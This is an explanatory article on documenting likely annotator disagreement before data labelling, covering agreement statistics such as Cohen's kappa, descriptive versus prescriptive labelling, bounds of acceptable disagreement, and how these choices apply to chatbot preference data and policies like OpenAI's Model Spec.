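# Documenting likely annotator disagreement before data labelling begins

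## Labels, agreement and the case for planning ahead

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching human judgements to raw data so that developers can use them to train or test a computer system. An annotator might mark thousands of social media posts as abusive or acceptable, or choose the better of two chatbot replies. Annotators often disagree. Some disagreement comes from confusing instructions or carelessness, but some reflects real differences of language, culture or opinion. A team can try to predict those differences before the main labelling starts, decide which of them the data should keep, and record its decisions while the task is still easy to change.

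### How labelled data is made

An annotation project starts with a set of items to label, such as posts, images or pairs of chatbot replies. The team writes instructions, a question and a list of answer options, then recruits annotators and collects their answers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. Practice differs between disciplines, but they found that teams generally design the task, collect labels, check their quality, and then either make repairs or decide which labels to keep.

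Teams commonly ask several annotators to label the same item and then combine their answers into one, a step called aggregation. They usually take a majority vote for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ratings. The result is the gold label, which everyone then treats as correct. Published papers are often vague about aggregation. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers where aggregation applied, 34% used majority voting, the most common method, and another 46% did not make clear how the answers were combined.

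Developers train a model to match gold labels, then score it by how often it reproduces the gold labels of items it has not seen. A labelling choice therefore affects both what the system learns and what counts as a mistake. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give an example from planetary science. Investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types, and it reached 74% accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types and trained a new classifier, it reached 92%. The right set of labels depends on what the classifier is for. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover might need a distinction that the 5-type version dropped.

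Chatbots depend on a kind of label called a preference comparison, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two replies and picks one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers use these choices as a stand-in because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that reply.

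Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, with scores r_A and r_B for replies A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. People still do a great deal of this kind of work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, several of whom were fired for using AI to do the work.

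### What agreement measures

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same item the same label. It is the standard check on labelled data. Klie and colleagues found it in 52% of the papers that used human annotators, far more than any other method of estimating quality.

The simplest version is a percentage, the number of items on which two annotators agree divided by the number they both labelled. The trouble with it is luck. If nearly every post in a collection is harmless, two annotators who click "harmless" without reading will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as one of the earliest and most common measures, corrects for this:

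kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of items on which the annotators agree. Pe is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and a negative value means the annotators disagree more than chance would predict.

Suppose two annotators each label 100 items "yes" or "no". They agree on 80, so Po = 0.80, and each of them says "yes" to 20% of the items. By chance, both would say "yes" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would say "no" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Pe is therefore 0.68, and

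kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

For the numbers to fit, both annotators must have said "yes" to the same 10 items and "no" to the same 70, and disagreed on the other 20. When one said "yes", the other agreed only half the time, which is poor if "yes" is the label that matters. If each annotator had said "yes" to half the items, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

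Kappa is hard to compare across datasets because it is sensitive to the balance of labels. James adds that the usual verbal grades for kappa, from "poor" to "almost perfect", have no universally accepted thresholds. Related measures handle more than two annotators, or items that some annotators skipped, and most also subtract the agreement expected by chance.

None of these agreement statistics can show that the labels mean what the team intended. For example, a team might ask whether posts are "threatening", meaning that they threaten the person reading, while both annotators take the word to cover any mention of violence, including news reports. The annotators would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would mark mentions of violence rather than threats against the reader. Harvey and colleagues warn about this case, in which annotators follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way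 or share the same flawed assumption. Agreement is evidence that repeating the measurement would give the same result (reliability), but showing that the labels capture the intended concept (validity) requires other evidence.

A low kappa is no easier to interpret. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of preference comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers manually reviewed samples of the disagreements and concluded that most came down to individual preference, though someone who saw only the kappas might blame the annotators. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split over replies of 356 and 53 words because people differ in how much they want to read.

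### Disagreement as noise and as information

The older view treats all disagreement between annotators as noise. On this view, each item has one true label, annotators make errors in finding it, and collecting several labels lets those errors cancel out. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes how annotation projects therefore try to minimise variation, on the assumption that less of it means better data.

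There is a decent case for treating annotator disagreement as noise. Some annotators click at random to get paid, and attentive ones get tired. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators on four language tasks gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. If annotators contradict their own earlier answers, their disagreement with others may not reflect a stable difference of opinion.

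The argument is weakest where it infers that an annotator who differs from the others is wrong. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) traces this inference partly to the two meanings of "bias". If the average label counts as the truth, anyone far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced or careless. An annotator who belongs to the community that a post is about may understand it better than the rest of the pool, in which case the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions or the items were at fault.

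The rival view, perspectivism, holds that variation between annotators can carry information worth keeping. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2021) describes a weak form, in which a team gathers as many annotators and labels as it can and takes their various perspectives into account when it produces a gold label. Other researchers go further and train models on each annotator's own labels without aggregating them.

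The two views lead to different interpretations of GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 short texts that 82 annotators labelled for the emotions they express. Klie and colleagues list it among datasets with errors and cite an estimate that up to 30% of its labels are wrong. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority. For "disgust", 27 of the 82 had a kappa below 0.3, even though their own labels counted towards the majority vote. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 27 may have been careless, but when a third of the annotators disagree that much with the majority, calling their labels wrong begins to need justification. We can't tell from either figure how much of the variation is error and how much is a real difference in what people find disgusting.

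Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which score chatbot replies, on their two datasets. When annotators had split over a pair of replies, the models scored one above the other by about as much as when annotators had agreed, even when training used every individual label. A chatbot that learns from such scores will learn one side's taste as though everyone shared it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that when several interpretations are valid, aggregation determines which of them reach the learning system.

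Under perspectivism, a team that keeps every label also keeps the spam, unless it has another way to catch it. Fleisig and colleagues accept that the approach will see limited use until methods for catching spam improve. Some people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed that their items were truly ambiguous, but they still needed a single gold label for the job at hand. A team therefore has to decide for each task which differences between labels to keep.

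### Deciding before labelling starts

Fleisig and colleagues place that decision before labelling begins, and the practice of documenting likely disagreement is based on a short passage in their recommendations for this stage. They recommend that if the team is going to limit which answers count as acceptable, it should set the limits explicitly. The team should also ask whom or what the data is for, and consider the likely axes of disagreement for the specific task. An axis is a difference between people, or between readings of the task, along which labels will probably divide. The examples they give include linguistic and sociocultural differences, ambiguous labels and differences of opinion.

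Limits exist in most tasks, whether or not anyone states them. An annotator can reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". With a word like "toxic" the boundary is much harder to place, and if the team leaves it unstated, the majority vote draws it one item at a time. Nobody can then say where the line runs, or argue that it runs in the wrong place. (How far to let annotators follow their own judgement, and how far to hold them to a written rule, is a choice in its own right.)

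Whose answers should count depends partly on who the data is for. A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, which suits a community setting its own norms but would make no sense for a task that needs medical training.

Listing the axes lets the labelling process capture important differences of opinion and minimise confusion. These two aims call for opposite measures. If a team labelling photographs foresees that annotators will disagree over whether a picture of a bird within a photograph counts as a bird, it can settle the question with one sentence in the instructions. For the necklace question, a rule that short replies always win would produce agreement but destroy the information the team wanted, so it makes more sense to recruit enough people to see how tastes divide and to store each person's answer. A team needs to consider why annotators would disagree before it can know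 which approach to use.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* is a position paper that argues from earlier findings and does not compare projects that planned for disagreement with projects that did not. Klie and colleagues, writing about quality control, similarly recommend starting with a planning phase to set the goal of the data and make the first choices about annotators, and ideally publishing those choices with the dataset. They also concede that few studies have measured what individual quality practices achieve. Together, the two recommendations lead to a pre-labelling record, a dated document that states the expected axes of disagreement and the team's decision on each.

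It is better to document likely disagreement before labelling begins, because combining several annotators' labels into one discards the evidence needed to fix problems later. Suppose three annotators read the comment "Great, another meeting" and answer the question "Is this hostile?" Two say "no" and one says "yes", so the team stores "no". The third annotator may have misread the question as asking whether the writer was annoyed, or may have understood it and considered sarcasm hostile. The first possibility calls for a clearer question and the second for keeping the dissenting label, but the file now holds only a "no", identical to the one it would hold if all three had agreed.

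Storing more detail helps, up to a point. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in released datasets. The first has only the aggregated label. The second gives the distribution, here two against one, which at least shows that annotators disagreed. The third gives each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, so a later user can check whether the same person calls sarcasm hostile every time. The fourth adds information about the annotators' backgrounds. Even that level omits the reason for a particular answer unless the annotator had somewhere to write it, and the team has to provide that space before labelling begins.

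Zhang and colleagues could study split preferences only because the creators of the two datasets still had the individual labels, which the public versions had left out. Users of a well-known collection of mushroom descriptions can't recover the information missing from its labels. Högberg and colleagues report that the labels came from a field guide, and that mushrooms of unknown edibility went into the "poisonous" class. That choice was cautious and perhaps good, but nobody recorded which mushrooms it affected, so species that experts knew to be poisonous now carry the same label as species whose edibility they did not know.

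## Deciding whether labels should record many views or apply one rule

A label can record an annotator's own view of an item or the result of applying a rule that somebody else wrote. A team has to choose between these before it lists the disagreements it expects, because the choice determines whether it should measure those disagreements or fix them.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive labelling asks annotators for their own judgement, so the labels resemble a very detailed opinion survey. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs labels of this kind. Prescriptive labelling asks annotators to apply one belief set out in the team's guidelines, even if they disagree with it. An engineer building a filter to enforce a social media company's content policy needs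 prescriptive labels, because the annotators' own opinions are not part of that policy.

### What each kind of labelling is good for

Descriptive labels show which items divide people. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that people in eight countries differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A developer can also estimate how acceptable users would find a model's decision by comparing that decision with the spread of labels.

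Descriptive labelling needs a lot of people, though. Three annotators per post can't represent a population, and a team may need dozens or hundreds for each item. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues mention collected labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples. Mistakes are also hard to spot because an unusual label may reflect an unusual opinion, and the team can conclude at most from a low kappa that the task is subjective. If the team then takes a majority vote, it discards the differences of opinion it set out to record.

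With prescriptive labels, annotators disagree either because someone misapplied the guidelines or because the guidelines were inadequate. The team can act on both problems, and kappa becomes a useful, though noisy, measure of quality. The guidelines also put the chosen belief in writing, so people outside the team can read it and object. They are hard to write because they have to cover nearly every item, and they can become very long. The Facebook moderation guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Annotators also need training and enough time per item to look things up.

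Röttger and colleagues mainly criticise datasets that choose neither approach. They describe a hate speech dataset whose creators, Talat and Hovy, gave annotators 11 criteria, one of which was whether a post "uses a problematic hashtag". Annotators applying that criterion had to decide for themselves which hashtags were problematic. The resulting labels don't record opinion well, because the other criteria constrained the annotators, and they don't record a consistent policy either, because annotators may disagree about which hashtags are problematic. A model trained on such labels learns an unintended mixture of opinion and policy. Of the 11 datasets on hate speech and abuse that Röttger and colleagues rated, four leaned descriptive, five leaned prescriptive and two fitted neither description. They chose the datasets selectively and relied on what the creators had published, so the count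 is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 annotators in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful. The posts came from an existing hate speech dataset, one of the two that the researchers had rated as neither descriptive nor prescriptive. They sampled only posts on which the three original annotators had split two to one, and the majority had chosen "hateful" for half of these.

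Each prompt began by asking the annotator to imagine seeing the post on social media. The rest of the wording differed between prompts, and the results differed too. Kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

| Group | What the annotators saw | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", with a request to give their own opinion and disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
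| Detailed rules | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a request for objective judgement, a warning to set personal feelings aside and a link to detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | The same question about criteria, followed by a definition: the post must be abusive, and must target a protected group such as women, or people for belonging to one | 72.5% | 0.15 |

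The detailed rules raised agreement far beyond what chance could explain. The short-definition group is the most relevant to labelling teams, because its instructions look like those of many real projects. Its annotators agreed no more than those who had been asked for their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. This happened even though the instructions contained a question about criteria and a sensible definition, and a reader would probably call the task prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with so little instruction tend to fall back on their own views.

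Everyone can see that a joke about women drivers targets women, but people disagree about whether it is abusive, and the definition leaves annotators to decide what that word means. A team that wants one rule therefore has to check that its instructions settle the items people are likely to argue about. If it can't write instructions that do, it would do better to ask openly for opinions and recruit enough people to make the answers useful.

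The experiment covers one task, with small groups from one country and posts chosen because people had already disagreed about them. Ordinary posts would probably produce more agreement under all three prompts. The published wording also suggests that only the detailed-rules group was asked to be objective, so the criteria alone may not explain that group's results.

The high agreement also does not show that the labels were right. An agreement of 93.7% with a kappa of 0.78 is possible only if roughly 17% or 83% of that group's labels were "hateful". The original majority votes were split evenly, so at least about a third of the new labels must differ from them. The detailed rules made the annotators consistent with one another, but judging whether those rules define "hateful" well requires examining the rules themselves.

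### Setting the bounds of acceptable disagreement

A team can also accept several labels for an item and rule out others. For example, annotators may label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". Fleisig and colleagues call such limits the bounds of acceptable disagreement.

Even a label as plain as "bird" needs a definition of what it covers. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) ran a contest in which people submitted images they thought an image classifier had labelled wrongly. Human raters then judged whether each label applied. For 1,433 of the 2,781 "bird" submissions, neither "yes" nor "no" reached 66% of the ratings. The proportion would be lower in an ordinary collection, because contestants were looking for difficult images. But artistic depictions were among the causes of disagreement, and any large collection will contain some.

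For the painting, a team only has to list the acceptable labels. Hate speech is harder because people disagree about where the limits themselves belong, and one list of labels can't serve for every post. It helps to write the bounds for kinds of item. A team labelling posts as "hateful" or "not hateful" might write:

| Kind of post | Labels that count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for violence against people because of their religion | "Hateful" only | The platform bans these posts whatever individual users think |
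| Attacks a politician's voting record | "Not hateful" only | The project covers attacks on people for belonging to a group |
| Quotes a hateful remark in order to condemn it | "Not hateful" only | The label describes the post, and the remark is someone else's |
| Uses a slur that members of the targeted group also use among themselves | Either | Informed readers disagree, and the team wants to know how they divide |

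Each row gives a reason that someone could dispute. For example, a member of a religious minority might argue that repeating a threat spreads it even when the writer condemns it, and could point to the row they think should change.

A team that keeps every label can also use bounds to catch spam. Fleisig and colleagues point to work that mixes in items on which nobody could reasonably disagree, and the rows with a single permitted label can supply these. An annotator who marks explicit calls for violence "not hateful" has made a mistake or isn't reading, but their labels for reclaimed slurs don't show whether they are labelling carefully.

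A bound can sound firm and still fail when people apply it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, developed a test for laws and policies that a labelling team could borrow. They show a varied group of raters a rule and a concrete case, then ask whether the rule permits the case. If x is the average answer, with 1 for "permits" and 0 for "does not permit", the disagreement on that case is

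disagreement = 4x(1 − x).

Disagreement on a case is 0 when raters are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. If 27 of 30 raters (a share of 0.9) say that the rule permits the case, the disagreement is 0.36. The rule's ambiguity score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

The full method also asks each rater whether the rule prohibits the case, because a rule may neither permit nor prohibit it. For example, "students cannot use AI for their homework" does not settle whether a student may use AI to quiz herself on course material. A rater who thinks the rule does neither counts as 0.5. If every rater answers that way, the disagreement is 1 even though they all gave the same answers, which is sensible because the rule does not settle the case. Scores are comparable only between rules tested on the same cases with the same kind of raters, but that is enough to choose between two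 drafts of a bound.

Dong and colleagues also tried language models as raters. Across 20 policies on campus speech, the models' ambiguity ranking correlated at 0.48 with the human raters' ranking. Simulated raters are therefore an inexpensive way to find cases worth putting to human raters, but not a replacement for them. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a rule was worked much less well. On rules written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were in practice, this method produced nearly the reverse of the intended order.

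When an item allows more than one label, the team should store all the permitted labels rather than choose one. Storing only one can lead developers to pick a worse AI judge, a model that rates other models' output, when they compare judges' ratings with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that a judge chosen using common comparison methods performed 34% worse than one chosen using a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

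### Deciding whose judgement counts

Teams need people to set the bounds and to supply judgements within them. Fleisig and colleagues describe practices ranging from "democratic", in which everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven", in which only informed people are asked. They treat lived experience as a kind of expertise. Teams readily accept professional training or fluency in a language as a qualification, but Fleisig and colleagues note, from interviews by Kapania and colleagues, that teams rarely recruit people for their lived experience.

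Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which Arora and colleagues asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. A journalist who has received threats may recognise a message such as "I know which café you write in" as a threat, though it might look friendly to a stranger.

To choose a point between recording many views and applying one rule, a team can ask what would make one answer better than another. Reading a medical scan takes special knowledge and setting a community's norms does not, but many tasks involve both kinds of question. For example, speakers of a local slang know best what a forum post written in it means, but all the forum's members should decide whether to allow the post. The team can ask the speakers what the post means, show their explanation to all the members, and then ask the members whether the post should stay up.

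If every vote counts equally, the majority can outvote a small group that bears most of the consequences. Restricting the vote to experts gives a lot of power to whoever decides who is an expert, and a team that recruits only activists, or only the company's lawyers, has largely determined its labels. Fleisig and colleagues propose making the choice explicit so that others can contest it, which seems right, but the team still has to defend it.

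This choice is separate from the one between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. The women journalists gave their own judgements, but only informed people were eligible. Conversely, a rule can come from a broad public. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the AI company Anthropic in which around 1,000 US adults proposed more than 1,100 principles for an AI model to follow and cast over 38,000 votes on them.

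### Objections to the two-way choice

Few tasks are purely descriptive or purely prescriptive. Fleisig and colleagues point out that many combine the two, as the table of bounds above does explicitly. *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora* (2025) describes a mixed task from linguistics. Annotators mark phrases that depend on an unstated link to something mentioned earlier, as "the door" does in "We reached the house. The door was open." They have detailed guidelines but must still judge what the text implies. Teams can still follow Röttger and colleagues' advice to aim for one approach if they apply it to each question rather than to the whole dataset. An annotator can follow a strict rule about which phrases to consider and then give a personal reading of the link, as long as the team stores the two answers separately.

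A team may also discover that it chose the wrong approach. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which annotators sorted sentences from commercial documents by the reason they gave for buying something. The buyers' workflow required exactly one category per sentence, so the task was meant to be prescriptive, and experts broke the categories down into nine yes-or-no criteria. Disagreement was concentrated in a few criteria, which suggests that clearer wording might help. But nearly half of the sentences that met any criterion fell into more than one category, and more careful annotation can't fix that. The team needs either a tie-breaking rule or a scheme that allows several labels per sentence. Rair and colleagues recommend checking for this overlap before anyone commits to gold labels.

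A more serious objection is that written rules always leave gaps, so prescriptive labelling never delivers the single belief it promises. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that some policies in a test of AI agents gave no guidance, or ambiguous or contradictory guidance, on situations they were supposed to govern, so an agent could fail for taking a defensible action. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that human annotators judging whether agents had followed policy agreed on only 65% to 74% of cases. Their labels converged after the researchers asked only about outcomes, but that is a narrower question than the original, and a team that makes the same change should record it.

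He and colleagues measured the gaps in 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's list of principles for how its chatbot should behave. Five AI models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For the rule that a reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. Human annotators might divide differently from AI models, but they seem unlikely to apply that rule consistently either.

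To deal with vague rules, He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from the law. One is to rewrite a rule until different readers reach the same result. The other is to keep the wording and tell readers how to interpret it, for instance narrowly, by its literal text, or broadly, by its purpose. Both made the AI judges more consistent, although the best way to interpret the wording varied from rule to rule. Annotation guidelines could apply the second remedy with a sentence such as "If the rule does not mention the case, choose the label that best serves its purpose."

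It also helps to know which guideline an annotator applied to each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that prescriptive projects usually lose this information, and proposes recording it. If two annotators chose different labels under the same guideline, that guideline is unclear, but if they relied on different guidelines, the guidelines may conflict. The paper warns that annotators who must report both a label and a guideline may pick the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

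Gaps in the rules are therefore a reason to test and revise them. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work, because guidelines cannot remove all personal judgement.

The remaining objection to a prescriptive dataset is that the one belief it encodes is the belief of particular people. Röttger and colleagues accept this, and warn that the process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. They reply that guidelines at least make the belief visible. That helps only if the team publishes the guidelines and somebody can change them.

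Asking the public to write the rules makes them more legitimate but not necessarily clearer. In the Anthropic project, participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers had to filter out such conflicts, and some remained.

### Applying the choice to chatbots

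The usual question in a preference comparison, "Which reply is better?", doesn't tell annotators whether to judge by their own preferences or by the developer's standards. The two can lead to different choices, as with a test request from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). A user who is about to address a company board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Suppose one reply does this and another adds that savings vary. Annotators asked which reply they would want will disagree, and each answer is useful information about what users like. If they are instead applying a written policy, they should all choose the same reply, depending on how the policy ranks following instructions against avoiding misleading claims.

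OpenAI has such a policy, the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version states that OpenAI trains its models to align with the document's principles, and that a defined chain of command settles conflicts between goals (OpenAI, 2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

Labelling replies against the Model Spec is difficult. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave three AI models the whole document and had them mark replies as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. The researchers designed the requests to set one value against another, so replies to everyday requests should be easier to label. However, the researchers traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the document's principles.

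A precedence rule like the chain of command matters because a list of principles does not determine how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) kept the principles fixed and varied how they were applied, for example by majority vote among the principles or by letting the most reliable applicable one decide. According to Dong and colleagues, these methods agreed on only 73% of labels. If annotators have a list with no order of priority, each will use their own order.

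OpenAI has also collected descriptive labels, in an exercise it describes on its alignment blog. Participants ranked several chatbot answers, then rated six criteria from −10 (a reply should avoid this) to 10 (a reply should do this). They could also add their own criteria. The ratings help explain the rankings, since two people may prefer the same answer for different reasons. But only the person who added a criterion rated it, so those ratings can't show whether anyone else shared the concern.

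Teams can also use each kind of label to correct the other. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Most of the views matched, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some that did not. A smaller team could similarly ask annotators two separate questions about the same pair of replies: which they prefer, and which follows the policy better. If most annotators prefer the reply that breaks the policy, the team has a reason to re-examine the policy, which it would have missed by asking only which reply was "better".

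## Listing the possible causes of disagreement

Once a team knows what its labels should record, it can list the reasons annotators are likely to disagree. Researchers have classified these reasons in several ways, and a team can use the classifications as checklists. However, the classifications don't always match, and the same word sometimes means different things in different ones.

### Data, task and annotators

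Xu and Jurgens surveyed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and divided its causes into three groups. Data causes lie in the items, which may be garbled, too short, or open to several interpretations. Task causes lie in the question, the answer options, the layout and the working conditions. Annotator causes include stable differences in values and background as well as tiredness and carelessness.

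A remark quoted in *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) illustrates all three groups of causes. Most annotators labelled "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich" negative, and a minority labelled it neutral. It is unclear from the remark whether the writer minded, which is a data cause. The word "sentiment" could refer to the writer's feelings or to the wording, which contains no complaint, and this ambiguity is a task cause. An annotator cause is also possible, since someone who has worked behind a counter may think the lapse too trivial to count.

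All three explanations could be true at once. Xu and Jurgens emphasise that causes interact, and that the same text can be clear for one task and ambiguous for another. If the question were "Did the customer have to ask for something?", nobody would hesitate over the sandwich. A team therefore can't judge an item's difficulty without looking at the question.

Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation from random variation. An annotator who counts every toy bird as a "bird" varies systematically, while one who occasionally clicks the wrong button varies randomly. Only systematic variation has a pattern that a model can learn and that a team can use to predict who will choose which label. For random variation, the team can at most predict when slips will become more common, for instance late in a long session.

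Task causes are easy to overlook because the team created them. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and had to decide how much text should count as one item. Witnesses and lawyers interrupted each other constantly, so annotators struggled to label single sentences. The team chose longer passages, expecting agreement to improve. But a stereotype that came up three times in a passage now counted once, so the team lost information about repetition that the study might have needed, since repetition probably affects a jury.

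### Five sources and their remedies

Harvey and colleagues classify problems by what has to change to fix them. They based their five sources on the 132 publications (1972 to 2026) and ten interviews described earlier. All ten interviewees held research roles in North America, and nine had both labelled data and managed annotation projects. The study defines the sources but does not estimate how common each one is.

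| Source | Definition | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Told to read whole reviews, an annotator scans for "great" and marks "Great, another delay" as positive | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or exclude them |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | The instructions ask for birds and don't mention paintings | Improve the instructions or the categories |
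| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | A photograph shows people in white coats, and the label is "physician" | Process the data differently or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions | Annotators judge whether a joke about a politician is offensive | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Annotator identity | The annotator does not belong to the group whose judgement the team wanted | Someone submits an AI model's choice when the team wanted a person's preference | Exclude those annotators |

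A team can make a labelling task impossible by how it prepares the data. Another interviewee asked crowdworkers to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. He could strip out the formatting code, which risked losing bold type and font sizes, or leave it in and make the text hard to read. If he stripped it out, an annotator could no longer tell that a website had printed its cancellation fee in tiny grey letters. Training annotators would not solve this problem, so the team would have to restore the formatting.

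Annotator identity is an odd item on the list because it doesn't always cause disagreement. A hundred labels from one AI model might match perfectly and still be no evidence of what people prefer. Agreement statistics won't reveal this problem, so the team has to look for it in how it recruits annotators.

The table's proposed remedy for subjectivity suits prescriptive labelling, but in descriptive labelling it might erase the differences the team wants to record. The table is therefore a good guide for diagnosing the causes of disagreement, but the choice of remedy also depends on what the labels are for.

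### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The managers mentioned earlier, who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, appear in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which draws on fieldwork in China. An earlier account of that fieldwork, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), describes clients who typically required overall accuracy above 95%. One worker reported targets of 98% and 99%. Penalties included pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining.

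An annotator can miss an accuracy target without making a mistake. Suppose a client demands 95% accuracy and 12% of the items have two reasonable readings. An annotator who labels everything else correctly but shares the client's reading on only half of the ambiguous items will score 94% and fail. Replacing that annotator won't help, because the next one will face the same instructions.

Penalties also make the real cause harder to find. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) reports that annotators hesitated to engage with ambiguous tasks, where their input was most valuable, because doing so might affect their error counts. According to *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), workers tend to think the people who set the task know more than they do, so they try to guess what those people would say rather than resolve the ambiguity. If everyone makes the same guess, agreement rises and the team doesn't learn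 that its instructions were unclear.

The opposite mistake is to record every disagreement as a difference of interpretation. Poesio and colleagues asked experts to examine a sample from a large collection in which people had marked what words such as "it" referred to. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 9% of the phrases were genuinely ambiguous, and that the other disagreements came from annotators' errors and from limitations of the labelling scheme and interface.

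### Labels that people read in different ways

Ambiguous labels deserve particular attention because a team can often find them before labelling begins. The simplest case is a category with two readings, such as "bird", which may or may not include a painting of a robin. The purpose of the data usually determines which reading to use. Someone counting wildlife would leave the painting out, while someone building an image search would probably include it.

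Some labels cause much more disagreement than others. Parrish and colleagues ran an image contest covering 23 labels, in which raters failed to reach a two-thirds majority on 3 of 55 images for "graduation" and 187 of 215 for "coach". Both are ordinary words, but a gown and a square cap are easy to recognise, while a person standing beside a sports field could be a coach, a parent or a substitute. It makes sense to go through the labels one at a time and ask what an annotator would have to see to say yes.

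Annotators can also choose different labels because categories overlap, as "painting" and "bird" do. If they may choose only one, ten people who agree completely that a picture is a painting of a bird can still split five to five, because each chooses the true description that comes to mind first. Unless the team accepts both labels, it needs a rule for which takes precedence, such as "choose the subject, not the medium".

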